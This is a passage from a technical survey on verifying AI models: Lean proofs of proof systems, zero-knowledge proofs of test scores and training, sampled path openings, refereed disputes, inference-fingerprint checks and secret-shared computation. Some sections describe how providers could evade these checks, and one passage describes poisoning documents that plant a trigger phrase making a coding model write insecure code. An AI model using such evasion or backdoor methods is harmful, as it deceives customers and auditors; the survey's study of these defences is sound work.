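The security argument for a proof system can run to dozens of pages, and reviewers miss errors. *ArkLib* calls such arguments "long, probabilistic, and intricate" and presents a library for checking them in Lean, a programming language in which a mathematical proof compiles only if every step is valid. The FlashProve team used Lean to prove that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge.

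The best evidence that formal verification helps is a mistake it caught. Succinct's VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to hash-based proofs, relied on about thirty pages of new arguments that outside experts had not reviewed. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Anthropic's Claude models to rewrite the main theorems and their proofs in Lean. VEIL's designers had called one protocol perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that someone without the secret could produce conversations with exactly the same probabilities as real ones. The formalization showed that the probabilities differed by a tiny amount. The error had no practical effect and did not concern soundness, but specialists had missed it in a document they wrote with care.

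The work took one to two times as long as writing the paper, instead of the usual ten times. Most of the human effort went into the definitions and theorem statements, because Lean cannot check whether these match what was intended. Claude made errors in them that were easy to overlook. It sometimes swapped the order of "for every" and "there exists", which is like confusing "every lock has a key" with "one key opens every lock". It also defined cheating provers that lacked some of the information a real one would have collected in earlier rounds. A soundness theorem about such a prover can be valid and still fail to cover real attacks. Dalal, whom Anthropic also lists among FlashProve's developers, recommends writing the statements by hand and using the model only for the proofs.

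A theorem can also depend on results that nobody has formalized in Lean. zkSecurity reports a formal soundness proof for FRI that is complete except for one result from the WHIR paper. That result is in the same family of statements about merged tables as the disproved conjectures, which is where the subject has recently been least reliable. FlashProve targets 128 bits of security, more than Sable's 103, but the two figures are comparable only if both systems rely on equally well-established bounds.

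In *FlashProve-Next*, Song labels each claim as checked in Lean, proved on paper, assumed, measured, estimated or open. The Lean part contains 696 declarations, but the argument that the fastest version of the prover reveals nothing secret is still labelled open.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that Lean itself had a soundness bug, for which its developers published a post-mortem in August 2026. The post still considers Lean code a useful signal, but says that readers should run some tests before trusting code that an AI wrote. For a proof system, a wrong definition seems much more likely than a bug in Lean, because each new protocol brings its own definitions, while thousands of projects use the same Lean checker.

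### From the theorem to the running program

FlashProve's release contains two verifiers, one in C++ for everyday use and a slower one in Lean. Pogorelec reports that the Lean proofs establish that the slower verifier accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, which is reassuring about ordinary proofs. But a cheat would look for a malformed file that only the C++ verifier accepts, and the test proofs may include nothing like it. A customer with a lot at stake can run the Lean verifier on the same file to avoid relying on the C++ code.

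Anthropic says that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three separate versions of the system, and does not promise that they match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper, and the release includes an interactive viewer to help.

Other teams are working on checking the running code directly. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) translates production code into Lean and proves properties of the result. It covers eight pieces of two widely used proof systems, Plonky3 and RISC Zero, including arithmetic modulo the same prime that Sable uses. Its main example is a small function that decides how far to fold a table in each round of FRI. An AI prover called Aleph proved that the function's answer never exceeds either of two limits. Both theorems are useful, but a broken function that always returned zero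 would also satisfy them. The paper reports that AI handled routine steps well, but people still had to decide what to prove and find the harder intermediate claims.

That work is getting easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A verifier is a good candidate for such proofs, since it is much smaller than a prover and the customer's confidence in an answer depends entirely on it.

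No part of FlashProve's prover has been formally checked. This threatens the secrecy of the provider's weights more than soundness, because a sound verifier rejects a false proof however the prover made it. If a bug caused the prover to reuse its random padding, every proof could still pass while the weights slowly leaked to anyone who collected enough proofs.

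## Proving a test score or a training run of a secret model

A proof of inference shows that an answer came from the committed model, but if the model is secret, the customer can't tell from the commitment whether it is any good. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider can keep a large model's architecture but choose weights that make it compute no more than a much smaller model would, and the proofs still pass. The customer therefore needs other proofs too, and Peng and colleagues name two kinds. One shows that a test score came from the committed model, and the other shows that the committed weights came from a stated training procedure on committed data.

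### One proof for a whole test

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proved test scores by combining many proofs of inference. Their software makes one proof per test question, with the question and answer public and the weights secret. Every proof contains a hash of the weights, so a reader can see that the same model answered all the questions.

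The provider can publish the whole bundle and let readers work out the score. Readers can then also calculate things the provider did not report, such as how a face recognition model's accuracy differs between groups, but a competitor can use the answers to train a copy of the model. To avoid this, the provider can make one outer proof that reveals only the score. Suppose the right answers to four questions are 7, 2, 1 and 0, and the model answers 7, 2, 1 and 6. The outer proof has to show that

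- all four inner proofs pass;
- they contain the same hash of the weights;
- the questions are the four on the published list;
- three of the answers are right.

For the last point, the prover can take the difference between each answer and the right one, apply the zero test used for the end-of-text marker, and add up the results. That gives 3 out of 4, or 75%. Without the third point, the provider could drop the last question and prove a score of 100%. A fairness claim works the same way, with a separate total for each group.

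In 2024, proving a test score was practical only for tiny models. Proofs for a network with 3,600 weights that classifies handwritten digits took 0.3 seconds per image, or about 50 minutes for the standard test of 10,000 images. Proofs for a language model with 250,000 weights took 2,781 seconds per token, and the prover needed a 219 GB file of parameters. At that rate, proving the score on a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would take 32 days.

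### Keeping the test secret until the model is fixed

A proved score can still be meaningless. If the provider knows the questions in advance, it can train the model to memorise the answers and then produce a valid proof of a perfect score. The provider can also test many models and publish only the best result. Among 100 models that guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, the best typically gets about 62 right.

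South and colleagues suggest that a regulator could hold a private benchmark and publish only its hash. If the questions were never released, readers would have to trust the regulator's choice of them, because they couldn't interpret a score without knowing what was asked.

*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) solves the first problem by setting the order of events. The auditor chooses what to measure and which values are acceptable, the provider commits to its weights, and only then does the auditor reveal the test texts. The usual measure is the loss, which is higher when the model gave lower probabilities to the words that actually came next. If it gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the loss is ln 2 + ln 4, or about 2.08. An auditor can compare the loss on texts about two groups of people, or measure it on a single private document, where an unusually low loss suggests that the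 model saw the document in training. The auditor needs new texts for each new model and has to insist that the provider commits to only one model each time.

For a text of 512 tokens, generating the proof on one A100 GPU takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it takes less than half a second. The 13-billion-weight model has about 50,000 times as many weights as South and colleagues' language model, and its proof takes about a twentieth of the time. But these times are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation, made on artificial data of the right size, so a complete proof for a real model may well take longer. Even at this speed, a test of 1,000 such texts would take 36 hours for the 13-billion-weight model.

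The "PoT" in the name stands for "proof of training", but the proof does not cover how the provider trained the model, so a provider that had stolen the weights would pass.

### Proving one training step

Training repeats the same step many times. In each step, the model makes predictions for a small batch of examples, and the training program works out how much each weight contributed to the errors and changes each weight slightly. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that proves that these steps were done correctly.

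Take a model with one weight, 3, which it multiplies by its input. The training example has the input 2 and the right answer 10, and the learning rate, which sets the size of the changes, is 1/8. The proof has to cover three calculations:

- forward pass: 3 × 2 = 6, so the error is 6 − 10 = −4
- backward pass: the gradient is −4 × 2 = −8
- update: the new weight is 3 − (−8)/8 = 4

The new weight predicts 8, which is closer to 10. The proof must also show that the example belongs to the committed dataset, that the old weight matches the previous commitment, and that the new weight matches the next one. In a real network these numbers are matrices. The backward pass adds about two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass, and sumcheck can prove all of them.

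Rounding causes more trouble in training than in inference because the updates are so small. If the prover stores weights in units of 0.001, updates of 0.0003 round to zero and the weight never changes. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by using finer units in its system, ZKAudit. Each halving of the unit nearly doubled the proving time, which rose from 47.5 to 328 seconds per image for MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights. With fine units, accuracy on three image datasets was within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training.

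Kaizen joins the steps by recursion. The first proof shows that one step turned weights W₀ into W₁. The second shows that another step turned W₁ into W₂ and that the verifier's program accepts the first proof. This works because checking a proof is a calculation, which the prover can prove like any other. The last proof therefore covers the whole chain, and the customer checks only that one. One repair for the Fiat–Shamir attack is to use a hash too long to compute in any circuit the system accepts. Recursion rules this out because the circuit has to compute the verifier's hashes.

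Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each training step on a batch of 16 images for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights. The proof is 1.36 MB and takes 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps. *zkLLMPoT* gives different figures: 882 seconds, 1.63 MB and 130 milliseconds. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that an earlier GPU system, zkDL, took less than a second per step for a network of the same size. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, neither zkDL nor Kaizen implements softmax, which language models need.

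### Fine-tuning proofs for larger models

Newer systems handle larger models by proving a lighter kind of training called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, so the provider commits to them only once. For each chosen weight matrix, it trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, two thin matrices of width 8 contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

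*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that proving one training step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using one example per step and one A100. Commitments take another 156 to 554 seconds. Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the same system under its later name, VeriLoRA. Proving a step on a 2,048-token example took 253 seconds for a 7-billion-weight model, which they report is about 11,100 times as long as the step itself.

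These figures may not cover the whole model. The ratio implies that an ordinary step took 23 milliseconds, but the forward pass alone needs at least 92 milliseconds at the A100's peak speed. Xia and colleagues' measurements of zkLLM, on a model of this size and a text of the same length, imply that proving the forward pass alone takes about 25 minutes. If VeriLoRA's 253 seconds cover only some of the layers, a complete step takes much longer. If only the 23-millisecond baseline is wrong, the overhead is closer to 1,000 times, which Xia and colleagues also report.

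Even at 253 seconds per example, a modest fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps with 16 examples each would take 47 days to prove on one A100. The provider could shorten this by proving many steps in parallel on more GPUs, because it has all the intermediate weights once training is over.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per LoRA step. Like Kaizen, the system folds the steps into one proof, which is 4 to 6 MB and takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so we can't tell whether this system is really faster than VeriLoRA.

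### What a large training run would cost

These results allow a rough estimate for training a large language model from scratch:

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the run | 400 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | Roughly Llama-3.1-405B, from 2024 |
| Arithmetic | 6 operations per weight and token | 2 in the forward pass, 4 in the backward pass |
| Speed of one H100 | 400 trillion operations a second | About 40% of its peak |
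| Proving overhead | 1,000 to 11,000 times | The two LoRA figures above |
| Price | $3 per GPU-hour | The same illustrative price as for FlashProve |

The training takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 25 million GPU-hours or $75 million. The proof would take 25 billion to 275 billion GPU-hours and cost $75 billion to $825 billion. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, it would take about 29 to 314 years. If Kaizen's 22 minutes is scaled up in proportion to the number of weights and examples, counting each token as an example, the proof would take more than a trillion years on one machine.

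The overhead is the least certain of these assumptions. Unlike LoRA, full training changes every weight, so the prover must commit to the whole model again after each step. At *zkLLMPoT*'s speed of 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, each commitment would take about 15 GPU-hours. With 15 million tokens per step, the run has a million steps, so the commitments would add only 15 million GPU-hours to a total of at least 25 billion. It is less clear whether so large a model would learn well in the whole-number arithmetic that the proofs require. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues showed that training works this way only for small image classifiers and a recommender system.

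Better provers could reduce the cost a lot. FlashProve's overhead for inference is below 100. A training proof with an overhead of 100 would cost $7.5 billion, which would still be far too expensive for a routine check.

### Rerunning parts of the training

An older approach that takes much less computation is to save evidence during training and repeat some of the work later. Jia and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, proof-of-learning, in 2021. The trainer saves copies of the weights (checkpoints) at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks a few intervals, reruns the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the saved checkpoint.

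The verifier has to see the weights and data for those intervals, so this works for a secret model only if the provider trusts the verifier with them. GPUs also round differently, so the verifier has to accept small differences. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) describes how an attacker can exploit this tolerance to forge a training history with less computation than real training takes.

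In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a related method, proof-of-training-data, which adds a test based on memorisation. Models usually predict text better just after training on it, so the verifier checks whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data the trainer claims to have just used. This can expose a trainer who used a different dataset, but a few extra documents would be much harder to detect.

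Xia and colleagues describe a recent system of this kind for fine-tuning. It commits to the values that pass between blocks of layers during training, and later reruns a random sample of the blocks inside trusted hardware. This slows training by 11 to 36%, compared with an overhead of 1,000 times or more for a proof. But it again requires trusting a chip maker, and a 14-billion-weight model needs 179 to 304 GB of storage per 2,048 examples, or roughly 90 to 150 terabytes for a million.

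Random reruns usually catch large frauds but often miss small ones. If a trainer tampers with 100 of 1,000 intervals, rerunning 50 at random finds at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If the trainer tampers with only one, the chance of finding it is 5%, and one interval may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. A zero-knowledge proof covers every step. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for on-demand audits in which the auditor trusts only cryptography, and sampling or trusted hardware for continuous checks.

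### Asking questions about hidden data

Once a proof connects a dataset to a model, outsiders can ask questions about both. In the first stage of ZKAudit, the provider commits to every training example and to the final weights, and proves that training on those examples produced those weights. It must take the examples in an order set by public randomness, because a trainer who controls the order can change how the model treats particular inputs without altering the data. In the second stage, an outsider sends a function of the data and weights. The provider computes the answer and proves that it comes from the committed data and weights.

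Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of several audits at 2024 cloud prices:

- To check whether a recommender system ranks a film unfairly low, the audit compares it with a random sample of others. A sample of 600 places it within 5 percentage points, with 90% confidence, for $0.42. Narrowing this to 1 point takes 14,979 samples and costs $10.59.
- To check whether a photographer's picture is among 1,020 training images, the audit compares the main features of each image with those of the picture. This costs $108.
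- To find out what a recommender system would have done with different data, the provider has to train it twice and prove both runs, for $8,456.

The system of Akgül and colleagues adds a manifest, a committed list of the data sources that gives each source's licence, preprocessing and quota. If the manifest limits one website to 10% of the examples, the proof fails when the trainer uses more.

### Lawful, complete and harmless data

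A commitment fixes the contents of a file but doesn't show where the file came from. If the manifest lists a pirated novel as public domain, the trainer's proof that it used only public-domain works will still pass. A data owner can publish a commitment to the records it has approved, so that the trainer can prove that every example is among them. The auditor then has to trust the owner's list instead of the trainer's. The image audit has a similar weakness. It counts two pictures as a match only if their similarity reaches a chosen threshold, so it might miss a cropped or redrawn copy.

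The dataset may also leave out material that shaped the model. Training often starts from an existing model, and the proof doesn't cover the data behind that model unless someone proved its training too. A trainer could use another model to paraphrase a forbidden book, then train on the paraphrase and commit only to that. And a proof about one model can't show that the company trained no others.

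Finally, training a model correctly on bad data still produces a bad model. Suppose someone slips a few hundred documents into the dataset that teach a coding model to write insecure programs whenever a certain phrase appears. The proof still passes, because every training step is correct and every document matches its commitment. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZKAudit does not protect against such poisoning. An auditor could ask whether the phrase occurs in the data, but would first have to know the phrase.

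## Cheaper checks: sampled openings and disputes settled by re-execution

A zero-knowledge proof covers every multiplication in the model, and the provider has to do the computation for it even if nobody doubts the answer. Other methods need less computation because they check a random part of the work, or recompute something only after two parties disagree. They catch fewer kinds of cheating, and most of them require someone other than the provider to see some or all of the weights.

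### Opening a random path through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the client checks a random path of neurons through the model. The provider runs the model, records the value of every neuron, and sends the answer with the top hash of a Merkle tree over those values, which commits the provider to them. After receiving the hash, the client draws a random number that picks a neuron in the output layer. The provider reveals that neuron's value, the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights on those connections, which it committed to in advance. The client recomputes the neuron from its inputs, then picks one of those inputs at random and checks it the same way, continuing until it reaches its own prompt.

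Take a network with the inputs 1 and 2 and two hidden neurons, A and B:

A = 1·1 + 1·2 = 3
B = 3·1 + 1·2 = 5
output = 2·A + 1·B = 11

Suppose the provider wants the output to be 12, so it changes B to 6 and recomputes the output. The client's first check passes, because 2·3 + 6 = 12. If the path then goes to A, the client finds no error and accepts the false output. If it goes to B, the client computes 5 instead of 6 and rejects. The chance of catching this cheat is one half, or 1 in N for a layer of N neurons.

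The protocol is much faster than zkLLM. For Llama-2-7B on a consumer GPU, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds and each opening took 0.007 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388.3 seconds to make a proof on the same machine. Checking took 12.44 milliseconds, against 2.36 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof was about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB. The comparison may unfairly favor the new protocol because its committed tables had 64 rows, which suggests a 64-token text, while zkLLM's usual benchmark is 2,048 tokens. Even if the commitment took 32 times as long, it would still take less than a fifth of a second.

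About half of the 3.4 MB is weights, which the client sees unencrypted. Opening a path reveals about 786,000 neuron values (192 rows of 4,096). If each value comes with one weight, a proof reveals roughly 0.01% of the model, and clients who pooled about 26,000 proofs would hold about 95% of it. The protocol in this form therefore suits only open models. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the path in zero knowledge instead of opening it, which should take far less work than proving the whole model, but they have not built this.

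### Which cheats a path can miss

The protocol works best against a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real values. To test this, Anchuri and colleagues fed values from the base Llama-2-7B into the weights of its chat version and measured how far the results were from the chat version's own values. Over 25 texts, the average gap rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge values with gradient descent, the method normally used to train networks. Across about 3.5 million paths, the gap never fell below 0.37.

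These gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure distance from the genuine values, which the client doesn't have. The client can only check that neighbouring layers are consistent with each other. If a forger alters one layer and computes everything after it correctly, the resulting values are far from the genuine ones but fail the client's check only at the altered layer, as in the example with neuron B.

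If the provider alters a single neuron in a layer 4,096 wide, one sampled path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching it. To catch it with 95% probability, the client would need about 12,000 paths. At 3.4 MB each, they total about 42 GB, roughly three times the size of the model. This cheat saves the provider little money, because it still has to run the real model to fill in all the other values, but it lets the provider change an answer. Anchuri and colleagues call protection against arbitrary cheating on language models an open problem. They also leave quantised models to future work, because a provider could hide cheating in the rounding errors, yet a quantised copy is one of the most likely substitutes for the real model.

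The client's random number has to come from a live exchange. If the provider derived it from a hash, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform, a forger whose values fail on half of all paths would need only about two attempts to get a path that passes.

Better commitments don't solve these problems. *TensorCommitments* (2026) replaces the Merkle tree with a tree of polynomial commitments, which cut checking time from about 17 seconds to 12 milliseconds in one comparison. But as *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out, a committed record can still contain invalid computation outside the part the verifier checks.

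### Two providers and a referee

A client can also give the same job to two providers and compare the results. If they differ, at least one is wrong, and the client has to find out which without redoing the whole job. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum solved this for ordinary programs with refereed delegation. Both providers start from the same state and finish in different ones, so there must be a first step after which their states differ. A referee, who can be the client, needs to recompute only that step.

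*opML* (2024) brought the method to machine learning on blockchains. A provider posts an answer, which others may challenge. If someone does, the two sides repeatedly halve the disputed stretch of computation until one processor instruction is left, which the blockchain executes. An answer becomes final only after the challenge period, typically seven days according to *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025).

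Halving takes few rounds even for a large model. Anchuri and colleagues describe a version that searches through the neurons. Llama-2-7B's record for a 64-token text has about 50 million values, so 26 rounds are enough to find the first disputed one. Each committed entry also contains a hash of all earlier values. Without it, two records could differ early but happen to agree in the middle, and the search would continue in the wrong half.

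Training is harder to check because each state is so large. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing the weights and optimiser data of an 8-billion-weight Llama model takes about 15 seconds, too long to do after every step. Providers therefore save only a few checkpoints and compute more if a dispute arises. In a run of 8,000 steps with 20 checkpoints, each interval is 400 steps long. The referee finds the first interval whose final hashes differ. Both providers rerun that interval with a checkpoint every 20 steps, then rerun the first 20 steps that end in different hashes, hashing after each step. To find the first step where their results differ, each provider repeats 420 steps, or about 5% of the run.

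The providers then list hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operator in that step (an operator is a single operation on whole tables, such as a matrix multiplication). If they disagree about which operator comes next, the referee checks the model's agreed structure. If they disagree about an input, the referee checks earlier commitments. The referee has to re-run an operator only when the inputs match and the outputs differ. Running one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

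Settling disputes this way requires at least one honest provider. This is a weaker requirement than an honest majority, because one honest provider can prevail against any number of dishonest ones. But if two dishonest providers give different wrong answers, the referee exposes one and accepts the other, and if they give the same wrong answer, no dispute arises. One intruder could compromise both providers if they rent the same data centre. Both providers also need the weights, so the developer of a closed model would have to give them to a second company.

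### When honest machines disagree

Refereed disputes only work if honest providers get exactly the same result. With floating-point arithmetic they often don't, because GPUs add numbers in different orders. *DiFR* cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times on a 235-billion-weight Qwen model with all randomness switched off, produced 80 different outputs. A referee would treat such differences as cheating.

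One solution is to make the arithmetic reproducible. *opML* uses whole-number arithmetic and floating-point routines written in software. Arun and colleagues keep ordinary floating point but fix the order of the operations. In a matrix multiplication, their RepOps library computes different entries of the result in parallel, in any order, but always adds the products within each entry in the same order. Fixing the order made inference take 98% longer and LoRA fine-tuning 126% longer for the 8-billion-weight model on an A100. With two providers, inference then takes about four times the GPU time of one ordinary run. The overhead for commercial services would be higher, because they normally use faster 16-bit or 8-bit formats and RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers. RepOps also works only on a single GPU, which rules out most large models.

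*TAO* (2025) instead accepts small differences between results. Providers use their normal software, which avoids the slowdown, and each operator has its own permitted error, based on theoretical rounding limits and measured differences between machines. If a result falls outside the limits, a search narrows the dispute to one operator, as in Verde. However, a provider can alter results within the permitted error. *TAO* studies such attacks and concludes that the limits are tight enough to withstand them.

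### Rerunning the text with the weights

A verifier who has the weights can check an answer without a second provider by feeding the finished text through the model in one pass, which is faster than generating it. *DiFR* estimates that checking is three to five times as fast as generation, while *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a training run on machines its organisers did not control, reports checks up to 100 times as fast.

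That training run used the method in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). After every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The provider stores them in 258 bytes, as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. The verifier then compares the stored values with those from its own pass through the model.

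Ong and colleagues reject a record if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in exponent (their rough size), or if the finer digits differ too much. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software had at most 28 exponent mismatches. Hidden additions to the prompt, such as an instruction to praise tacos, caused at least 67, and a different model caused at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests. Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the honest runs, which partly explains the lack of false alarms, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough that the exact limit hardly matters. They expect smaller changes to be much harder to detect, including light fine-tuning, minor edits to the prompt, and 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

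A provider can also evade the check by generating the answer with a cheap model, running the advertised model once over the finished text, and recording the values from that run. The record then shows what the advertised model computes on that text, but not that the advertised model would have generated it.

*DiFR* closes this gap by checking the choice of words. The provider and verifier agree on a seed for the random numbers. Many servers pick a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. Suppose "on" scores 5.0 and "under" 4.6, and the seed gives them noise of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 5.1 and 5.5, so the next token should be "under". If the provider returned "on", the verifier records a difference of 0.4. Rounding can change the choice only when two totals are nearly equal, and more than 98% of tokens in honest runs matched exactly. The verifier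 averages the differences over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is too high. A second version compares a few random combinations of the model's internal values, which the provider must record.

The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. AUC is the chance that a batch of tokens from a cheating provider looks more suspicious than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the average share of cheating batches caught when at most 1% of honest batches are wrongly flagged.

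| What the provider changed | What the verifier compares | Tokens per batch | AUC | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | Tokens | 100 | 0.978 | 59% |
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | Tokens | 300 | 0.999 | 95% |
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | Internal values | 2 | 0.9997 | 97% |
| Stored attention data cut to 8 bits | Tokens | 1,000 | 0.979 | 44% |
| Stored attention data cut to 8 bits | Tokens | 10,000 | 1.000 | 100% |
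| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Tokens | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0% |

The temperature change went undetected because the honest runs came from two types of GPU, and the differences between them were as large as the effect of the change. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, it could detect the change from a few thousand tokens.

A batch of 300 tokens can come from a single answer, so this method can catch a heavily quantised model in one reply. Subtler changes show up only over thousands of tokens, and then the result applies to the whole batch. If a provider changes only a small share of the answers in a batch, the unchanged answers make the changes harder to detect.

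Customers can already use the method on open models if they set the temperature to zero, because the provider then picks tokens without random numbers. In November 2025, *DiFR* tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's and Silicon Flow's results were consistent with the precision they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass such a test by using the real model only for requests at temperature zero. To check normal traffic, the verifier needs the provider to accept a seed and disclose how it picks tokens.

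### Full proofs for a random sample

For a closed model, no outsider can rerun the text, but the provider can make full zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of its answers. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of selection and 300 answers are false. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The total number of answers doesn't affect the chance of detection, which is the same for 300 false answers among 30,000 as among 30 million. With 69 false answers the chance is about 50%, and with 10 it is less than 10%. Spot checks therefore deter a provider who routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but offer little protection to a customer targeted with a single altered reply.

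With FlashProve, proving 1% of short answers nearly doubles the provider's GPU time. Proving 0.1% adds only 7 to 10%, but the provider would then have to give 3,000 false answers before the chance of catching at least one reaches the same 95%.

The calculation holds only if the provider fixed all its answers before anyone drew the sample. A provider that knows in advance which answers it will have to prove can run the real model for those and cheat on the rest without risk. To fix its answers, the provider could, for example, publish a Merkle tree of the day's prompts and answers, and each customer could check that their own exchange is in it. The random numbers used to draw the sample must come from a source the provider can't influence. A sample misses all 300 false answers about 5% of the time, so a provider that could secretly redraw it would get one with no false answers after about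 20 attempts. Refusing to prove a selected answer must count as a failure, because otherwise the provider could refuse to prove the false ones.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) achieves the same order of events with an auditor who sends questions like any other customer and reveals itself only after it has the reply. With every reply, the provider commits to the scores behind each choice of token or expert, about 1 KB per token, so it can't change them afterwards. The auditor can then demand a proof. But the auditor samples only its own questions, so it would miss a provider who treats one particular customer differently or who recognises the auditor's account.

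Chan and colleagues combine hardware attestation with random proofs at a rate of about 1%. In their algorithm, this is the chance that a batch of answers gets checked at all, and the provider then proves only one answer from that batch. If a batch has 100 answers, each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection. With 300 false answers in 300 different batches, the chance of catching at least one is about 3%, whereas it would be about 95% if each answer had a 1% chance of being checked.

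The same multiplication applies when a system samples both answers and parts of answers, which *Seal, Then Sample* treats as two separate budgets. If the provider proves a random tenth of the layers in 1% of its answers, an answer with one false layer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection. A 95% chance of detecting at least one again requires about 3,000 such answers.

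## Two-server inference: computing on secret shares

With secure multiparty computation (MPC), two servers can run a model together without either being able to read the weights or the question. They compute on secret shares, which are random-looking pieces that reveal a value only when combined. In contrast, refereed disputes need two providers that can both read the weights, and a provider that makes zero-knowledge proofs can read every question it answers.

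### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

To share the number 5, a customer picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 60, for server 1 and gives server 2 the difference, 5 − 60, which is 42 modulo 97. Either piece alone is equally likely to be any number in that range, so neither server learns anything about the 5.

The servers can add two shared numbers without exchanging messages. Suppose they work modulo 97 and hold 7 as the shares 20 and 84, and 5 as the shares 60 and 42. Server 1 adds its two shares to get 80, and server 2 adds its own to get 126, which reduces to 29. These are shares of 12, since 80 + 29 = 109, which reduces to 12. Multiplying a shared number by a publicly known one also requires no messages.

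Multiplying two shared numbers is harder. The product (60 + 42) × (20 + 84) contains the term 60 × 84, and neither server knows both factors. The usual solution, which Donald Beaver proposed in 1991, uses a triple prepared in advance: two random numbers a and b and their product c, all in shares. Here the triple is (3, 4, 12):

| | x | y | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 60 | 20 | 90 | 30 | 25 |
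| Server 2 | 42 | 84 | 10 | 71 | 84 |
| Shared value | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y, and sends the other server the results. Both now know that x − a = 2 and y − b = 3. This reveals nothing about x and y, because a and b are random and nobody knows them. The product is then

xy = (a + 2)(b + 3) = c + 3a + 2b + 6

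which contains only additions and multiplications by known numbers. Server 1 computes 25 + 270 + 60 + 6 = 361, or 70. Server 2 leaves out the 6, which only one of them should add, and computes 84 + 30 + 142 = 256, or 62. The two results add up to 132, which is 35 modulo 97.

The servers must use each triple only once. If they used the same a to hide the number 9, they would open 6, and they could compare it with the earlier 2 to learn that the second number is 4 larger than the first. They need a large supply of fresh triples, usually from a dealer, a third party that hands them out before the question arrives. The servers can also make triples together, but that takes much more work.

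Each time the servers multiply two shared numbers, they must therefore send each other a message and wait for the reply. Matrix products need less communication per multiplication, because one triple of matrices is enough for the whole product. To multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, each server sends about 34 million numbers, although the product takes 69 billion multiplications. If the weights are public, the servers can multiply by them without exchanging any messages.

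### Why softmax and activations dominate

Other operations can't be done on each share separately. Suppose the servers hold 35 as 70 and 62 and want to divide it by 10, rounding down. If each divides its own share, they get 7 and 6, which add up to 13 instead of 3, because the shares add up to 132 and only become 35 after subtracting 97. Comparisons have the same problem, since neither 70 nor 62 alone shows whether the hidden number counts as negative. A model has to round after nearly every multiplication, make a comparison for each activation, and compute a maximum, many exponentials and a division for each softmax.

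Function secret sharing (FSS) handles these steps with few messages. Suppose the servers hold shares of x = 5 and need shares of ReLU(x). The dealer picks a random mask, say 90, and writes out a table of ReLU shifted by 90 rows, so ReLU(5) is in row 95. It splits every entry into two shares and gives each server one table of shares. The servers then open x + 90 = 95, which reveals nothing about x, and each reads row 95 of its own table to get its share of ReLU(5).

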